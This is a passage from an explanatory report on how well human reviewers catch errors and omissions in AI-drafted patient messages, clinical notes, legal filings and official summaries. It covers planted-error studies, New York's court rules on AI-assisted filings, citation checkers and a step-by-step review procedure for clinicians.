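- out-of-date advice on COVID-19 vaccination;
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot;
- a reply about stomach viruses to the parent of a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes.

At least 65 per cent of the physicians missed each fault, and between 35 and 45 per cent sent the faulty drafts without any edits, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. Only one physician corrected all four. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?*

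These figures also show that an edit is weak evidence of careful review. For each faulty draft, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed the fault and at most 9 sent the draft unedited, so at least four edited the draft but left the fault in place. A hospital that counts edits as evidence of careful review would have wrongly counted those physicians as careful reviewers.

The drug name and the vaccination advice are errors of commission. The other two faults are omissions of a warning that the patient urgently needed. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of each kind, and conclude that people, unlike judge models, do not seem to miss omissions more often than errors of commission. But with 20 physicians and two faults of each kind, the study has only 40 decisions per kind, so a difference of about 20 percentage points could be due to chance even if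 all the decisions were independent. The study therefore gives much stronger evidence that reviewers miss most faults of both kinds than that they miss both kinds equally often.

In the survey afterwards, 90 per cent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 per cent said the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant. The study cannot show whether the drafts made the physicians perform worse, because every participant received them. Some might have missed the child's ketoacidosis even when writing a reply from scratch.

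A manager could easily overlook this problem. Suppose an average physician approved all 14 sound drafts and missed two-thirds of the four faulty ones. The physician would have approved about 16.7 of the 18 drafts, or 93 per cent, without substantive changes. Either a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer could produce that approval rate. To tell which, the manager also needs to know how many faulty drafts the reviewer catches, which requires knowing which drafts were faulty.

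### What a clinician's signature adds

Clinicians may be more wary of AI-drafted replies in live use than the physicians in the simulation were. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In the real-world pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit those they did use. The review also found inconsistent time savings. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per reply in one study, which reviewing and editing might cancel out.

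A statement that a person has reviewed a message can be part of the draft itself. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication*, an early study from 2024, includes a draft about a patient's knee and elbow that ends by saying a named person had "reviewed and edited" the message. If a physician sent such a draft unread, the patient would still be told that someone had reviewed it.

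Unlike the physicians in the experiment, the clinician who signs a scribe's note took part in the consultation, and so may remember that the patient mentioned amoxicillin and notice that the note omits it. But memory fades between the call and the signature, and clinicians leave things out of their own notes too. When Fox and colleagues audited clinician-written British notes, 56 per cent of the discrepancies with the transcripts were missing facts. They used models for the audit, however, and some of the missing facts may not have belonged in a concise note.

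*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) explains why this matters. A second reader makes a process safer only if the two readers do not fail on the same cases for the same reasons. If m is the chance that the model leaves a fact out of the draft, then

P(fact missing from the signed note) = m × P(clinician misses the gap | model left the fact out)

Suppose the model leaves out 15 per cent of important facts and the clinician would forget 15 per cent. If their failures are independent, the signed notes will lack about 2 per cent (0.15 × 0.15). If they always miss the same facts, perhaps because the patient mentioned them in passing, the notes will lack the full 15 per cent. According to the paper, official guidance on clinical AI consistently calls for human oversight but rarely specifies where to put it or how to tell whether it works.

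The experiment on patient messages suggests that the true figure for scribes could be nearer the worse end of the range. The scribe census found omissions at a rate of 154 notes per 1,000. If clinicians caught a quarter to a third of these, between 103 and 116 notes per 1,000 would still have an omission after being signed. This estimate is rough because a reply to a patient is a different kind of text from a note.

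### An argument that review cannot find omissions

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, takes a darker view of human review. He works for the New York courts, and his paper examines the rules that require lawyers to review AI-assisted filings. His argument about omissions, set out step by step, is this:

1. An omission in a filing is something that should be there and is not, such as a controlling precedent or a material fact.
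2. Nothing in the filing points to what is absent.
3. Someone who reviews the filing examines only what is in it.
4. So reviewing the filing cannot reveal an omission.
5. The only way to find one is to redo the work that the tool was meant to do.
6. So a lawyer cannot fully meet a duty of careful review by reviewing the filing, "even in principle".

Williams does not state the third premise separately, but the argument depends on it. It is the weakest premise, because experts bring knowledge to what they read. Williams cites a New York judge who called it a major problem that AI-assisted filings ignore controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division ("jurisdictional slippage"). A judge who knows those decisions can notice that one is missing without repeating the research. Similarly, the physicians who caught the two omissions in the patient messages knew what the symptoms meant and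 had the patient's message in front of them.

The planted-error study is therefore evidence against the fourth step as a claim about every reviewer. It is compatible with the narrower claim, which seems right, that a reviewer with only the finished text and general knowledge cannot find a missing fact that is specific to the source record. A doctor cannot know from medical training that this patient started amoxicillin five days ago. At best, a doctor who reads the repaired note about the rash will notice that it doesn't mention medicines and ask about them.

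Whether the fifth premise holds depends on the source. A lawyer has no complete list of relevant cases, so looking for a missed precedent can mean repeating the research. A telephone call has a transcript of fixed length, and listing its critical facts takes less work than writing a note because the reviewer can ignore most of the conversation and does not have to compose anything.

Williams draws a similar contrast between finding documents and generating them. Lawyers use software to find relevant documents in large collections, and courts have accepted this for over a decade. Because the collection is fixed and people can label a sample of it, researchers can estimate what share of the relevant documents the software found. Williams argues that generated documents lack these advantages, since each is a particular piece of writing. But a hospital can identify the critical facts in each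 of 100 transcripts and count how many appear in the notes. The count would show the hospital how much checking the notes need, although any later note could still omit something critical, such as an allergy.

The checklist results only partly support this reply, because Fox and colleagues' pipeline still missed about three-quarters of the omissions. A list makes it possible to find omissions, but the checker may still miss them, and the list can't help with facts left off it.

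### Three clinicians with the source in view

Bedi and colleagues had three clinicians each review 25 documents, some with flags from the researchers' system and some without. The flags marked possible omissions in the source and possible hallucinations in the summary. The clinicians read both texts, highlighted source sentences that they thought were important but missing from the summary, and then edited the summary.

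Without flags, the clinicians found 70, 63 and 20 per cent of the omissions in the answer key. With flags, they found 71, 76 and 33 per cent. The overall gain of 9.9 percentage points was not statistically significant, and the study is too small to rule out either a large benefit or none. The result on the researchers' main measure looks better, but that measure counts an omission as found if the program flagged it, even if the clinician did not highlight it. The clinicians highlighted only 52 per cent of the flagged sentences, though some of the rest may have been false alarms.

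Without flags, two of Bedi and colleagues' three clinicians found well over half of the omissions and the third found only a fifth, whereas the physicians reviewing patient messages in Biro and colleagues' study caught at most about a third. Bedi and colleagues had told their clinicians to look for source material missing from the text, while Biro and colleagues' participants were working through an inbox. That instruction may explain part of the difference, as may the choice of documents, the definition of an omission and variation between individual clinicians. Nobody has yet compared the two ways of reviewing on the same texts with enough reviewers to settle the question.

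### Certification and sanctions in court

New York's court system adopted a statewide policy on AI-assisted filings in March 2026, known as Part 161, and it took effect on 1 June. The policy permits the use of AI and offers a model rule that each judge may adopt. According to Williams, anyone who files before a judge who has adopted the rule must:

- understand the "capabilities and limitations" of each tool;
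- "carefully review" any filing that AI helped to prepare;
- "independently ensure" that it contains no "fabricated or fictitious cases, statutes, or other material".

The signer certifies that the review took place, and the court may impose sanctions if the review did not meet the standard. The same rule applies to people who represent themselves. They have no legal training and may have used AI because they could not get a lawyer.

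Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the national ethics guidance, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer may check less if earlier testing gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams objects that lawyers have almost no published error rates for particular tools on particular tasks, so they cannot tell how much checking is enough. For example, a lawyer who has safely used a program to summarise short documents has learned little about how it will handle a long trial record.

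In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case decided in Mississippi in June 2026, a lawyer filed documents with hallucinations even though the lawyer's firm had a written policy requiring independent verification of AI output. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI. Williams blames the policy for not specifying how much verification the tool and the task needed. That may be too generous to the lawyer, since looking up every case would have caught an invented one. Williams's criticism applies better to misread judgments and missing authorities, where it is much less obvious when to stop checking.

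Certification still has some value because it identifies one person who must answer for the filing, and the threat of a sanction gives that person a reason to check it. But certification doesn't catch faults by itself, and courts tend to punish the faults that an opponent or a judge can easily prove. A lawyer with limited time therefore has good reason to check the cases the draft cites rather than search for authorities it left out.

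### Citation checkers and their sellers

Looking up cases is the easiest step to automate. The Daily Record's *As AI hallucinations hit court filings* quotes the makers of three such products. CiteSentinel flags cases and statutes that might not exist. CiteCheck AI also checks whether each citation matches the case it names, and Clearbrief displays the source documents beside the brief. All three makers benefit if lawyers believe they need a checker, and the article gives no independent figure for how many errors any of the products catches.

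Clearbrief's founder, Jackie Schafer, argues that her company's checker is safe because it follows fixed rules and writes no text, so it cannot hallucinate. That design would stop the checker from inventing cases, but it would not show that the checker notices when a brief misdescribes a real one. CiteSentinel's co-founder said his company was still working on a feature to test whether a case supports the claim that cites it.

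In an independent 2026 benchmark, which Williams summarises, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson planted errors in legal briefs and tested how well AI models could find them. The models reliably found nonexistent cases and mismatched names, but were unreliable at finding wrong page references and misrepresentations of what a case said. The most sensitive system found 83 per cent of the errors, but more than half of the citations it flagged were correct. A lawyer could tolerate that rate of false alarms in a brief with 20 citations, but Schafer points out that briefs often contain hundreds.

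The last citation check also has to come after the last automated change. In a Maryland case, a federal judge ordered two partners at a law firm to explain "rampant citation issues" in several briefs. The lawyers said they had researched the cases in Westlaw, an established legal database, and had used a closed AI system only to edit the briefs. The editing introduced the inaccurate quotations, so a check before the edit would have missed them.

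The table compares these checks with the clinical ones.

| Check | What it can catch | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up each citation | Invented cases, wrong names | Misdescribed cases, missing authorities |
| Reading each cited source | Misquotations, unsupported claims | Missing authorities and facts |
| Certification with sanctions | Nothing directly, though it encourages checking | Whatever the signer does not check |
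| Sign-off from memory | Faults that conflict with what the clinician remembers | Anything the clinician has forgotten |
| Listing facts from the source first | Listed facts that the text lacks | Unlisted facts, most invented statements |

### Summaries of interviews for officials

Government departments face the same problem as clinicians, with higher stakes for the person interviewed. The UK Home Office evaluated AI summaries of asylum interviews in 2025 and counted those that were faulty or lacked references. An official can see at once that a summary has no references, but has to open the right passage of the interview to find a wrong arrest date. If the summary leaves out a threat that the applicant described, no reference will lead to it, and the official has to read the interview itself. An official who trusts the summary because its references work could refuse a claim without learning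 of the threat.

People who know policing well have asked for checks on AI but disagree on how strict they should be. In *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation*, Jorgensen, Reilly and colleagues (2026) asked 15 police officers and staff, 11 community representatives and 4 academics to rate the risk of 13 uses of AI in British policing. Five groups of participants rated software that transcribes or translates calls, statements and interviews. One group called it low risk, three called it medium risk, and one called the risk unacceptable. A medium rating meant that the software should be used only in specific contexts and with rigorous checks.

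Jorgensen and colleagues note that guidance for British police tells forces to evaluate such tools for racial disparities but offers little advice on how. Forces rarely carry out or publish these evaluations. Williams makes a similar complaint about lawyers, who have a duty to check but no agreed measure of whether the check works.

### Reviewing the telephone consultation

The studies above suggest a simple order of work for a note such as the one about the rash, in its original five-sentence form:

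1. Read the transcript, before opening the draft, and list the critical facts.
2. Look for each listed fact in the draft.
3. Check each sentence of the draft against the transcript.

A reviewer has to list the facts before reading the draft, because someone who has already read it may list only what it contains. To prevent this, Fox and colleagues made their program stop if any of the note's text had reached the model that lists the facts.

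The reviewer also needs a written rule for which facts are critical. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the importance of the same facts without written criteria, the models' agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. With written criteria, two graders reached 0.66, although that comparison used different models and a different set of facts. For the telephone call, the rule might be to list anything that could change what the next clinician does about the patient's safety. That gives four facts: the new amoxicillin (F5), the possible childhood reaction to penicillin (F6), the clinician's remark that she could not examine the patient (F9), and the advice to call back (F10).

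In the second step, the reviewer finds F10 in the draft but not F5, F6 or F9. A second look is worthwhile before recording a fact as missing. In one of Fox and colleagues' tests, a model rechecked 299 facts that another model had judged absent from a note and found 79 of them, or 26 per cent. It had to quote the words in the note for each fact it found, which is a good rule for human reviewers too.

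The third step finds the two unsupported sentences.

| Fault in the original note | Where the procedure finds it |
|---|---|
| Amoxicillin missing | Step 2 |
| Possible penicillin reaction missing | Step 2 |
| No mention that the clinician could not examine the patient | Step 2 |
| Invented examination | Step 3, and probably step 2 |
| Patient's guess recorded as the cause | Step 3 |
| No mention that the contact was by telephone | Neither, because it was not on the list |

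A reviewer will probably find the invented examination early, because a search for F9 will turn up "Examination shows a raised red rash", which contradicts it. The missing telephone contact shows the limit of the method, although a reviewer who corrects the examination might well add the telephone contact too. In the repaired note, a reviewer would find nothing wrong at the third step, since the transcript supports all four sentences, but would still find F5, F6 and F9 missing at the second step.

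The cost depends mostly on the length of the transcript. The times below are assumptions for a call of about four minutes, not measurements.

| Task | Assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the transcript | 600 words at 240 words a minute | 150 seconds |
| List the critical facts | 4 facts at 10 seconds each | 40 seconds |
| Look for them in the draft | 4 facts at 5 seconds each | 20 seconds |
| Check the draft's claims | 10 claims at 10 seconds each | 100 seconds |
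| Total | | 310 seconds |

Reading only the 36-word note would take about 9 seconds. For a clinician with 20 such calls a day, the full procedure would take 103 minutes, which could easily exceed the time the scribe saves. Links from each sentence to the transcript would shorten the last task, but not the reading needed to make the list.

A shorter version relies on the clinician having been on the call. As soon as the call ends, the clinician writes down the critical facts from memory, then opens the draft and looks for each one. On the same assumptions, this takes 60 seconds a call, or 20 minutes a day. It would catch the missing amoxicillin if the clinician remembered it, and probably the invented examination. It would not stop the clinician from accepting the washing powder as the cause, or catch a critical fact that both the clinician and the scribe had missed. A clinic could use the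 short version for every call and the full one for a random sample, which would also show how often the short version fails.
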